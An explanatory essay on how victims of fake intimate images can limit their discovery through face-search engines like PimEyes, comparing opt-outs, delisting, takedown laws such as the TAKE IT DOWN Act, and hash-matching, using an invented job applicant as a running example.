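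Clearview AI's opt-out form is open to residents of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Utah and Virginia, according to DeleteMe's *Clearview AI Opt Out Guide*. AgainstData's *How To Opt Out of Clearview AI* shows that Colorado residents can request deletion and also opt out of profiling. Illinois residents have a form because of a 2022 settlement. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* reports that Clearview agreed in the settlement to block their face templates from search results, which it can do only if it keeps a template of each applicant. Opting out can keep an old fake out of a police search, but it doesn't affect job applications, because private employers cannot search Clearview.

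### Whether opt-outs hold

Cher Scarlett's case remains the best-documented test of opting out of PimEyes. She sent the company a photo of her teenage self and a scan of her government ID, and in early April 2022 it said by email that it had removed potential results containing her face. A month later, with her permission, the New York Times searched for her again and got more than 100 results, including the explicit pictures, according to the report in the Star Tribune.

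Gobronidze explained that an opt-out hides only photos "with a high similarity level" that are in the index at the time. People who want to stay out of the results need to apply regularly, with several photos. He compared explicit pictures to the Hydra, which grows two heads for each one cut off. His explanation of the opt-out's limits is plausible, but Scarlett's request should have had a good chance of working, because she submitted a photo from roughly the same age as the pictures she wanted hidden.

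PimEyes also probably does not need to limit opt-outs to images already in its index. To send its customers alerts, the company must compare new pictures with a face it has on record, and it could use the same comparison to hide new pictures of people who have opted out. Techjockey, a software directory, lists managing "current and future results" among the features of PROtect, one of PimEyes' paid plans. Subscribers may therefore get lasting protection that free applicants have to keep renewing.

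How much renewal helps depends on how quickly new pictures arrive. Suppose that matching pictures enter the index at random, *r* of them a year on average, and that each opt-out clears everything there at the time. If a person opts out every *T* years, the chance that at least one picture has appeared a time *t* after the last request is 1 − e^(−rt). Averaged over the interval, the share of time in which a search would find something is

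$$1-\frac{1-e^{-rT}}{rT}$$

With one new picture a year, someone who opts out annually is findable for about 37 percent of the time, and someone who does so every three months for about 12 percent. The weeks that the company takes to process each request would add to both figures. Quarterly requests mean sending PimEyes a photo and an identity document four times a year, indefinitely. A Washington Post columnist who did it once resented even that, and wrote of giving a selfie and driving licence to "a company I don't trust", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *PimEyes 'Made a Public Rolodex of Our Faces'. Should You Opt Out?*

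Nobody seems to have published an audit of face-search opt-outs in 2025 or 2026. *Let My Data Go* found various kinds of non-compliance among data brokers, but its requests were in the names of invented people. Brokers had no information about these people to delete, so the study could not measure whether real people's requests work.

### Paid removal

When Scarlett clicked on an explicit picture in 2022, PimEyes offered to exclude it from public results, but only if she subscribed to a PROtect plan, which then cost between $89.99 and $299.99 a month. She called this "essentially extortion" and bought the most expensive plan. Gobronidze rejected the description and pointed to a free tool for deleting individual results. CPO Magazine reported that users had to look through the privacy policy to find this tool. PimEyes later refunded the $299.99.

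Techjockey lists PimEyes' PROtect plan from $34.99 a month. According to PimEyes' home page, *Face Search And Reverse Image Search Engine*, the plan includes "Result Management", but a takedown agent, who helps get pictures removed from other websites, costs extra. The agent could be worth paying for, because hiding a result on PimEyes affects only PimEyes, while a picture deleted at its source disappears from every engine's results once the indexes update.

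Some general data-removal companies also handle removals from face-search engines. Optery, whose plans start at $3.99 a month, covers FaceCheck.ID through what it calls custom removals. The evidence on such companies concerns names and addresses held by data brokers. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (2025) concluded that the services were largely ineffective. It cites an earlier test by Grauer, in which seven services removed an average of 35 percent of people's profiles, while people who made the requests themselves removed 70 percent. Grauer's test had only 32 participants, fewer than five per service, so it is weak evidence about any one company.

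Faces may be harder for an agent to handle than addresses. The agent needs the client's photo, and for PimEyes her identity document too, so at least one more company holds both. The agent can save her the work of repeating requests, which helps if each request stops working over time, but it has no more power over the engine than she does.

### Many engines and one deletion law

Opting out of PimEyes has no effect on FaceCheck.ID or any other engine, because each company has its own crawler, index and opt-out form. FacePrivacy AI counts more than ten public engines. Someone opting out of all nine services in Silverman's 2025 survey would have to send a photo of her face to nine operators, some of them anonymous, and do the same for each new service that opened.

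California's Delete Act of 2023 lets a resident send one deletion request to every registered data broker through a state website, which opened in January 2026. The law required brokers to start processing the requests that August, and to check for new ones and delete again at least every 45 days. Free face-search opt-outs lack this repeated deletion.

The law covers a face-search company only if it is a registered data broker. Clearview has been on the register since July 2020, according to the California Attorney General's *Data Broker Registration for Clearview AI, Inc* (2020). Companies in Dubai or Belize might not register, and California would struggle to make them. Even a company that complies in good faith could find nobody to delete, because the state website identifies people by details such as name, date of birth, email address and phone number, and an index of nameless faces contains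 none of these. A deletion platform for faces would have to collect residents' photos and pass them, or templates made from them, to the companies that residents least want to have them.

In the EU, a person can demand deletion under the GDPR without using a company's form. But PimEyes did not answer Matthias Marx's request in 2020 and still has not, even though Hamburg found its conduct illegal.

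### The case for searching for oneself

The companies' strongest argument is that face search protects people, because they can't ask for the removal of pictures they don't know about. Ines, for example, has never heard of the fake on the forum. Hash-matching services need the picture itself, which she doesn't have. A face search could show her the page before a recruiter sees it, in time for her to ask for its removal.

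PimEyes lets a user upload up to five photos at once, which improves her chances if she doesn't know which of her pictures the maker used. Its alerts could tell her about a repost within days. Gobronidze gave the more ordinary example of a Times journalist who found a photo of herself that she disliked in a photographer's advertising and could then ask him to take it down. Parents also used PimEyes to find pictures of their children they had not known about, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children’s faces* (2023).

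Independent researchers see some value in the general idea. *Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (2024), a research agenda, suggests that content-matching systems may help people who suspect that their intimate images have become public. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) notes that victims otherwise have to find and report the material separately on each platform, which takes time and can traumatise them again. A helpline could run the search and review the results so that the victim need not see them. But no helpline seems to have published figures on how often it uses face search or how many images it removes as a result. The public evidence is mostly individual stories and the companies' marketing.

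Scarlett's story supports both sides. She was glad to have found the pictures before anyone used them against her, but anyone else could have run the same search. She put her early discovery down to luck and thought that PimEyes "shouldn't exist at all".

Some of those other users might harm the person they search for. Köver found in October 2026 that PimEyes still required users only to tick some boxes. In a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the technology researcher Stephanie Hare was asked what was stopping people from searching for others and answered "Literally nothing". Blackburn pointed out in her 2025 letter that PimEyes demands official identification from people who want to leave its results but not from people who want to search them. The cheapest plan includes ten alerts, and she also warned that a stalker could set one up for his victim's face.

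### Cost, distress and the risk of uploading a face

PimEyes advertises "blur-free images" as a benefit of its paid plans, so a woman who sees an indistinct sexual thumbnail may have to subscribe to learn whether the face is hers. FaceCheck.ID offers up to three times as many results to people who buy credits. Gobronidze said in 2022 that PimEyes earned most of its money from PROtect subscribers. PimEyes therefore profits from people's worry about pictures that its index makes easier to find.

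PimEyes also returns pictures of strangers from pornography sites, so a result may not show the woman who searched. If she is looking for fakes of herself, these pictures are particularly hard to rule out. She could normally dismiss a picture because the body or room is unfamiliar, but she would expect that in a fake. A search that finds nothing isn't conclusive either, since the engine may have missed a fake or never reached it.

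Searching also means giving a company an image of one's face. In August 2026, Arntz and others reported that the researcher Jeremiah Fowler had found more than nine million image files from ClarityCheck, some 450 gigabytes in all, in an open cloud database. The files had no password protection, and Fowler found their addresses in the code of ClarityCheck's site. Bada (2026) noted in *9 millions de photos exposées* that the service had promised "private and secure" searches.

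ClarityCheck disputed that the files had been public, because search engines did not list the address needed to reach them. This defence relies on practical obscurity, which is weak protection when the address is in the site's code. Nobody knows how long the files were open. Fowler had warned the company, but it closed off access only in July, after WIRED magazine contacted it. ClarityCheck says that it doesn't use facial recognition, but that makes little difference to the people whose faces it exposed. Arntz points out that people can't replace a face as easily as they can reset a leaked password.

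The leak also affects people who never used the service. ClarityCheck's users tick a box to confirm that they own a picture, appear in it or have permission to upload it, but nothing stops them from lying. Some of the nine million pictures therefore probably show people whom somebody else was looking up. TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* warns of identity theft.

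PimEyes promises on the same page that it never stores uploads without permission and that it never stores them at all, discarding each search after returning the results. Neither promise can be quite true for a customer with an alert, because the company has to keep the photo or something computed from it to recognise the face later.

### Limiting searches to the searcher's own face

Several critics have proposed that engines should let people search only for their own faces. In CPO Magazine's article, John Gunn, chief executive of the security company Token, describes how this could work. A new customer would submit a passport or driving licence, which an identity-checking company would verify. The engine would then use its own face recognition to reject any uploaded photo that did not match the customer. This check compares only two faces, which software does far more reliably than searching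 billions.

This would preserve most of what the companies say face search is for. Ines could still find the fake and set up an alert, but a recruiter, a former boyfriend or a visitor to the forum could not look her up. Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar at Cornell University, told the New York Times that relying on a tick-box was "absurd", and that a company offering only self-search should be transparent and open to audits.

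YouTube already offers a similar tool on its own platform. Since October 2025, creators who submit an identity document and a short selfie video have been able to see videos that appear to use their face.

PimEyes already requires a document for every opt-out, so it has little basis for calling identity checks impractical. The checks should also lose it little business if Gobronidze is right that most of its money comes from PROtect subscribers, and if those subscribers are mostly protecting themselves. If the checks would instead drive away most of its customers, PimEyes is not mainly a self-protection service.

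A better objection is that identity checks would create a store of documents and faces that is more dangerous to leak than ClarityCheck's pictures, unless the checking company deletes them and passes on only a yes or no. Some victims also won't want to identify themselves to a firm in Dubai. An abusive partner could force a woman to verify herself and then read the results, and identical twins could search for each other. The checks would also end some defensible uses. One technology executive told the Times that he used PimEyes to identify people who harassed him on Twitter under false names but with their real photos. The search company would still hold face templates of everybody else, so the European objection to the index would remain.

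PimEyes' block on searches of minors shows that a company can refuse some searches. Malwarebytes reports that in October 2023, after press coverage of AI-based threats to children, PimEyes introduced software that estimates whether an uploaded face belongs to a minor. By then, PimEyes had banned more than 200 accounts for inappropriate searches of children's faces. The software struggled with teenagers, and a Times test found that its accuracy varied with the angle of the photo. Some errors are unavoidable, because a face doesn't visibly change when someone turns 18. Checking that an uploaded face is the searcher's own would be easier, since the software would have a verified photo to compare it with.

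The block also shows a drawback of simple rules, because it made no general exception for parents looking for pictures of their own children. Human-rights organisations that work on children's issues can still search, so PimEyes does decide whom to trust in some cases. It could also trust helplines that search on behalf of victims.

### Why altering one's own photos comes too late

Researchers have also developed ways to confuse the software, such as Protego, which subtly alters a photo before its owner posts it. If Ines had altered the portrait on her CV this way, a recruiter who uploaded it might not find the fake. But even if she altered every new photo, the fake's own template would still be in the index and could match any unaltered picture of her, such as a screenshot from a video interview or a photo taken with the camera button on PimEyes.

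*FoggySight* (2020) takes the opposite approach and adds pictures to the index. Volunteers post decoys, which are photos altered so that the software mistakes them for the protected person, to try to crowd the real pictures out of the results. With access to the engine's recognition model, the volunteers needed two to four decoys for every picture already in the index. Against commercial systems whose workings they didn't know, they needed 36 per picture, with much heavier changes to each photo. At that rate, protecting somebody with 20 pictures online would take 720 decoys.

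Even a successful decoy campaign might not hide a synthetic intimate image. Decoys work best when the engine shows only a few results, but the 2022 search for Scarlett returned more than 100. Someone scrolling through them would notice a sexual picture among the ordinary ones.

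## Delisting from general search engines and removal at the source

Besides opting out of face-search engines, a victim can ask a general search engine to delist the page that shows the fake, ask the website to delete the picture, or give platforms a fingerprint of the file so they can block copies. Delisting does almost nothing against a face search. Deletion by the website helps the most, but it is hard to get from the small sites where many of these pictures end up.

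### Delisting by Google and Bing

Google accepts requests to remove a fake picture from its search results if it shows an identifiable person nude or in a sexually explicit situation and somebody distributed it without her consent. She can start the request from the picture in Google's image results and specify whether it is real or AI-generated. *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search* (Wong, 2026) describes changes that began in February 2026. She can now report several pictures in one form and ask Google to filter further explicit results out of similar searches. The filter may be the more useful change because it can hide pictures she has never seen.

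Delisting is of little use to Ines, the applicant in the invented case, because her fake never came up in searches for her name. It matters much more to someone like Taylor, whose false OnlyFans account used her name.

Microsoft handles requests for Bing through a general reporting form, which since May 2026 has let people state whether a picture is real or AI-generated. Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* reports that by the end of August 2024, Bing had acted on 268,899 images that matched fingerprints from StopNCII, a hash-matching service for intimate images. This is one of the few published figures on delisting, but it covers real pictures as well as fakes and doesn't show how many people they depict. Members of a British parliamentary committee have complained more than once about fakes in Bing's results, as Microsoft acknowledged in a letter to them.

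The best evidence on speed concerns copyright requests. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 54,000 reports that used American copyright law to get intimate images removed, covering over 85 million web addresses. When the request had no commercial purpose, Google delisted more than half of the addresses within 48 hours. The median page took over 45 days to disappear from the website itself, and only 5.39 percent did so within 48 hours. A face-search engine's crawler could therefore still reach a page for weeks after Google had delisted it.

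### The European right to delisting

People in the EU can also demand delisting under data protection law, a right that comes from the EU Court of Justice's 2014 ruling in *Google Spain*. A search for Mario Costeja González's name brought up two 1998 newspaper notices about the auction of his property to recover social security debts. The Court held that Google was responsible for its own processing of personal data, separately from the newspaper, and could therefore have to remove the links from the results for his name even if the newspaper had published the notices lawfully and kept them online.

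The judges reasoned that a name search gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life that would otherwise be very hard to put together. The US Supreme Court made a similar point about rap sheets in 1989. But a search engine may keep a link if the public has a strong interest in it, for example because the person holds public office. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not require Google to delist a page worldwide, so a recruiter outside the EU may still see it.

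*TU and RE v Google*, decided in December 2022, is closer to the case of a fake. Two people connected with a group of investment companies wanted Google to delist articles they said were false, along with thumbnails of photos that showed them living in luxury. The Court ruled that Google must delist a page if the applicant shows that a significant part of it is manifestly inaccurate. She must supply the evidence she can reasonably be expected to find, but she doesn't need to win a lawsuit against the publisher first. Google has no duty to investigate the facts itself.

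If Ines's fake did come up in a search for her name, she could send Google the original holiday photo, which has the same pose and background. Someone whose fake came from an image generator has no original to show and may instead have to explain how her body differs from the one in the picture.

The Court also said that a search engine must judge thumbnails by the information in the pictures themselves and any text shown beside them in the results, without considering the context of the page they came from. This helps victims because a nude thumbnail of a private person contains no information that the public has a legitimate interest in knowing.

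Both rulings concern searches by name, and the Court does not appear to have decided a case in which the query was a face. Its reasoning applies at least as well to faces, because a face search also gathers scattered items into a profile of one person, and a portrait often singles someone out better than a common name does. PimEyes could still argue that the right covers only searches by name.

Ines would hardly need the analogy, because she can demand deletion from PimEyes directly under the GDPR. In the Google cases, the judges weighed the applicant's privacy against the public's interest in finding information, because Google has a lawful reason to index the web. A face-search engine has no legal basis for its face templates, so there is little to weigh against her privacy. Her claim is therefore legally stronger against PimEyes than against Google, but Google has offices in the EU and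 answers requests, while PimEyes has ignored Matthias Marx's since 2020.

### Fifty fake nudes on X

Until recently, most American websites had no legal duty to delete an intimate image that someone else had posted, unless the victim held the copyright. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested what difference the copyright made. They generated nude pictures of five people invented with AI and posted 50 on X from ten new accounts. Posing as the people depicted, they reported 25 pictures as copyright infringement and 25 under X's rule against non-consensual nudity.

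X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the others in three weeks and took no action against the five accounts that had posted them. The test covered one platform and a small sample, but a difference of 25 removals to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Few targets of fakes can use the copyright route. Copyright in a photo normally belongs to whoever took it, so Ines would have a claim if the holiday photo was a selfie and probably none if a friend took it. She would also have to give her legal name, address and contact details, which the website passes on to the person who posted the picture, identifying her to him if he didn't already know who she was.

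X also acted faster than the 45-day median in the copyright study, probably because the pages most often reported there for non-commercial reasons were on smaller websites, not on large platforms with staff and lawyers.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, changed this. It immediately made publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime, and from 19 May 2026 it also required platforms to remove them, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act*. Platforms have 48 hours after a valid request to delete the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and delete known identical copies. The person depicted or an agent she has authorised can make the request, and she doesn't need to own the copyright. The law covers fakes as well as real images.

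The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, so a platform that ignored 100 requests could owe $5.3 million. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC recommends giving every request a tracking number and making the process easy for people without an account. It also suggests, but does not require, that platforms use hash-matching to stop deleted pictures from being reposted.

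Nobody seems to have repeated the X experiment since the deadline. The evidence on platforms' reporting systems from around that time is mixed at best. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* compared the systems in May 2026 and found that they varied widely and were sometimes hard to locate. Bluesky did not appear to let people report a fake without a profile. Instagram's app had a small note at the bottom of the screen that led to a form elsewhere. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025) reports interviews with 13 victims of intimate image abuse, who described reporting as hostile, opaque and ineffective. In a 2026 Harvard white paper, Harlan and Jo likewise call the systems inconsistent and burdensome. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges companies to publish figures on the requests they receive, which would show whether they meet the deadline.

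Qiwei Li, who led the X experiment, said in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) that legal pressure works and "platform goodwill doesn't". But Li also warned that a law requiring fast removal risks collateral damage. Face search makes one kind of wrongful removal more likely, because a woman who finds a lookalike's nude picture may believe it is a fake of herself and report it. A platform with 48 hours to decide has a strong incentive to delete the picture, even if the performer in it published it willingly.

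### Whether the rule covers face-search engines and foreign hosts

In warning letters dated 20 May 2026, the FTC (2026) set out who must comply. A "covered platform" is a website, app or online service that serves the public and meets at least one of two further conditions:

- it primarily provides a forum for content from its users, such as messages, videos or images
- it publishes, curates, hosts or makes available intimate images without consent "in the regular course of trade or business"

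*May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* notes that internet access providers and email services are exempt. The forum with Ines's fake is clearly covered, since its users supply the content.

A face-search engine is not a forum, because other visitors can't see the photos that its customers upload, but it has a better chance of meeting the condition about the regular course of business. PimEyes deliberately crawls pornography sites and shows thumbnails of the pictures it finds, including fakes, so it arguably makes them available every day. PimEyes could answer that such images are a tiny share of its index, and that Congress meant the condition to cover sites that deal in them. Under a broader reading, Google's and Bing's image searches would also be covered platforms.

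The FTC has not settled whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers search engines. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, a post by the American campaign group NCOSE, lists 15 large companies that the FTC sent letters to before the deadline, including Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet. Both companies also run services that host users' content, so the letters don't show that the FTC considers search engines covered. Its letters to 12 nudifier sites are more suggestive, because the FTC wrote that it had reason to believe these sites were covered, even though a nudifier makes pictures for customers and need not have a forum. It added that the letters were not a formal determination.

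If the rule did cover PimEyes, Ines could require it to delete the fake from its index within 48 hours instead of waiting up to four weeks for an opt-out. The company would not need a template of her face to comply, because it would only have to recognise that one picture. She would have to make a separate request for any other fake.

The definition doesn't require a website to be American, so it can cover a foreign host, but the penalty is harder to enforce against one. If the forum's operator lives abroad, has no assets in the United States and ignores the request, the FTC has the same difficulty collecting money that European regulators have with Clearview AI. It can seek a court injunction, but the operator can ignore that too.

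Prosecutors have more options, including seizing web domains. In June 2026, the Justice Department used the criminal part of the Act for the first time to seize two domains that had served hundreds of thousands of fakes, according to the department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared their evidence with France. French police arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

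In September, New York prosecutors seized the domains of 12 more sites, which showed about 1,200 people, according to *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, 2026). They relied on state law. Lane (2026) reports in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* that the case began with one woman's complaint, that nobody had been charged, and that the district attorney acknowledged many more sites were still running.

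Seizing a domain takes away a site's address. The files stay on the server unless police seize that too, so an operator who is still free can reopen under another name. The method suits sites that exist to show fakes, but a judge is unlikely to let prosecutors seize a general discussion forum because one of its threads contains Ines's picture.

Companies that supply such sites could act without a court order. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale checked 400 web addresses in early 2026 and found 88 sites with synthetic intimate images, 38 of them devoted to the material. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports that, among the identifiable suppliers of those 38 sites, Cloudflare appeared most often for hosting, Google for security certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail for email. The largest site of this kind closed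 in May 2025 after a service provider it called critical permanently withdrew.

The FTC does not yet appear to have announced a penalty under the 48-hour rule. It opened a complaints website in May, and in September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for people whose images are still up after 48 hours. In April 2026, a man who had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone became the first person convicted under the law's criminal provisions, after pleading guilty to publishing fake intimate images.

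### Britain and the European Union

Britain is adopting a similar deadline. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) describes an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that orders platforms to act within 48 hours. The deadline adds to the Online Safety Act of 2023, which already requires platforms to deal with illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces that Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In May 2026, Ofcom announced that it would require new measures against intimate image abuse.

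The British Act regulates search services as well as platforms, so it may reach face-search engines more easily than the American one. Its definition of search covers searches made by any means, including with an image. A service that searches many websites for an uploaded face and has enough British users would therefore seem to qualify, and would have to reduce the risk of people encountering illegal content in its results. Ofcom does not appear to have made this argument, and a fine, like other fines, would be hard to collect in Dubai.

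The EU's Digital Services Act requires websites that host users' content to let anyone report illegal material and to decide on each report in a timely and diligent way, but it sets no fixed deadline, such as 48 hours. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual fakes without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm, and to make prompt removal possible, including through binding orders to hosts. Member states have until June 2027 to put the directive into national law. The EU's new ban on software that generates such images does not remove pictures already posted on a forum.

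The Digital Services Act is a poor fit for face-search engines. It defines a search engine as a service that accepts queries "on any subject", and PimEyes accepts only faces. In addition, the Act's reporting duty applies to hosts. The GDPR therefore remains the better European tool against an index of faces.

### How hash-matching works

StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults stop known pictures from spreading without showing them to anybody. The victim selects the picture on her own phone or computer, which computes a fingerprint of it, called a hash. StopNCII sends only the hash to participating companies. A company that finds a file with a matching hash can remove it if the picture breaks the company's own content rules, according to Engadget's *Microsoft joins coalition to scrub revenge and deepfake porn from Bing*. Take It Down, run by the National Center for Missing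 and Exploited Children, does the same for pictures of people under 18.

Participants in StopNCII include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit. Bing was the first search engine to join, according to SWGfL's *Microsoft Bing Becomes First Search Engine to Partner with StopNCII.org*. Google later announced that it would use the hashes too (PPC Land's *Google teams with StopNCII to combat intimate image abuse*). According to Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026), the checks extend beyond Bing to the free version of Teams, OneDrive and Xbox. No face-search engine seems to take part, although one easily could by checking its index against the hashes.

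The hashes have to tolerate small changes, since every platform compresses pictures in its own way. A simple kind of hash shrinks the picture to a small grid and records, for each pair of neighbouring squares, which is brighter. That gives a string of, say, 64 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their strings differ, and treats the pictures as copies if the count is no higher than a limit τ:

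$$d(h(x),h(y)) \le \tau$$

*h*(*x*) and *h*(*y*) are the hashes of the two pictures, and *d* is the number of positions at which they differ. The hash of a recompressed copy might differ from the original's at two or three positions. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ at about 32, because they agree at each position about half the time.

If a platform set τ at 10 and the hashes behaved like random coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would pass as copies about once in 100 million comparisons. Checking a million new uploads against a million stored hashes takes a trillion comparisons, so the platform would wrongly flag about 10,000 pairs. Raising τ to 16 would catch more heavily altered copies, but false matches would then occur about once in 26,000 comparisons. Real systems use longer hashes and better methods, but they also have to trade missed copies against false matches.

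Hash-matching can therefore miss an altered copy. Li and colleagues, in their study of X, call it a partial solution because people can easily edit a picture and upload it again. Hash-matching misses new fakes entirely. If the student who nudified Ines's holiday photo ran another of her photos through the same tool, the result would have a different pose, body and background, and its hash would not match the first one's.

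Face search can recognize a person in an edited image, so a copy that gets past a social network's hash check can still come up when a recruiter uploads a portrait of the person shown.

Platforms could also use face matching to catch new fakes of people who ask for protection. They would then have to store victims' face templates and check everyone's uploads against them, and the rules on biometric data exist to restrict this kind of database.

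### Copies that outlive a takedown

Pictures often come back after a takedown. Li and colleagues note that a copyright request removes only one copy, and people repost the same content on other platforms or even on the same site. A request can also draw attention to a picture that few had noticed.

Suppose a fake is on *k* sites and half of all copies disappear every 45 days, which is slightly faster than the median in the copyright study. If the sites act independently, the chance that at least one copy is still online after *t* days is

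$$1-\left(1-2^{-t/45}\right)^k$$

A single copy has a 50 percent chance of surviving 45 days. With five copies, the chance that at least one remains for a recruiter to find is 97 percent after 45 days and still 28 percent after 180 days. Real copies probably last longer, because a host that has ignored requests for three months is unlikely to respond in the fourth.

Closing a site does not remove copies that people have saved, either. The Princeton study *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* counted posts on three other websites until September 2025, after the largest site for sexual deepfakes had shut down. One forum's section for fakes gained about 737 more posts a week than the study's model predicted, and about 111 more new contributors. A board for requesting sexual pictures gained about 3,300 posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 requests there, 86.1 percent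 were for fakes, mostly of private individuals such as wives, colleagues and classmates.

The increase varied by site. On one, posts tagged as fakes did not rise faster than expected, and on another the growth began before the shutdown. The researchers counted posts and did not trace individual pictures, so they can't say how many were copies from the closed site. They found no sign that any of the three websites was taking pictures down, but this was before the 48-hour rule took effect. The closed site had itself started a week after Reddit banned a forum for deepfakes.

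Posts on one forum in the study could contain only a link to a file-sharing service, so a victim who wants a picture deleted may have to write to both the forum and the company that stores the file. The same forum showed its section for fakes only to registered users, which would keep out a crawler without an account. The request board deletes its threads after a short time, but an outside archive keeps copies, which the researchers used as their data.

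A face-search engine can also hold a copy. If it stores a small version of each picture with the page's address, it can keep showing the fake image of Ines after the forum deletes the original, until its crawler returns and updates the index.

### What each remedy would do for Ines

Suppose a friend comes across the fake and tells Ines before she applies to the accountancy firm. The table shows what each remedy would do. The last column refers to the five premises of the amplification argument: the image is online, an engine has indexed it, the engine matches the face, an employer searches by face, and the result sways that employer.

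| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Link it cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting by Google or Bing | The page from that engine's results | The page, and every face-search result | None. It closes the route by name |
| Takedown by the forum | The forum's copy | Copies elsewhere, and small versions in face-search indexes until they update | Image is online |
| Seizure of a site's domain | The address of the whole site | The files, if the server survives | Image is online, perhaps only for a while |
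| Hash-matching | Close copies on participating services | The forum's copy, altered copies and new fakes | Image is online, on those services only |
| Face-search opt-out | Matches from one engine's results | The page, and all other engines | Engine has indexed it, if the company deletes the entry, or engine matches the face, if it only hides the result |
| Deletion by a face-search engine under the GDPR | Her templates and pictures in that index | The page, which the crawler may collect again | Engine has indexed it |

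None of these remedies affects whether an employer searches or how he reacts, but a successful takedown protects her against more searches than the others do. In the earlier example, which used made-up values, the image had a 50 percent chance of being online and she had about an 8 percent chance of losing at least one of twenty jobs. If asking the forum to delete the only copy reduced the chance that the image was online to 10 percent, her risk would fall to about 1.6 percent. Opting out of one engine would reduce her risk as much only if every recruiter used that engine.

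Ines should save the fake and create a hash of it before asking the forum to delete it. Once the page is gone, she may have no file left to hash, and the student may still have his. She can lawfully save the picture because she was 19 in the photo. Someone who was under 18 should ask a helpline or the police first, because saving it can be a crime. She should contact the face-search engines last, after the forum has deleted the picture, since a crawler could otherwise collect it again.
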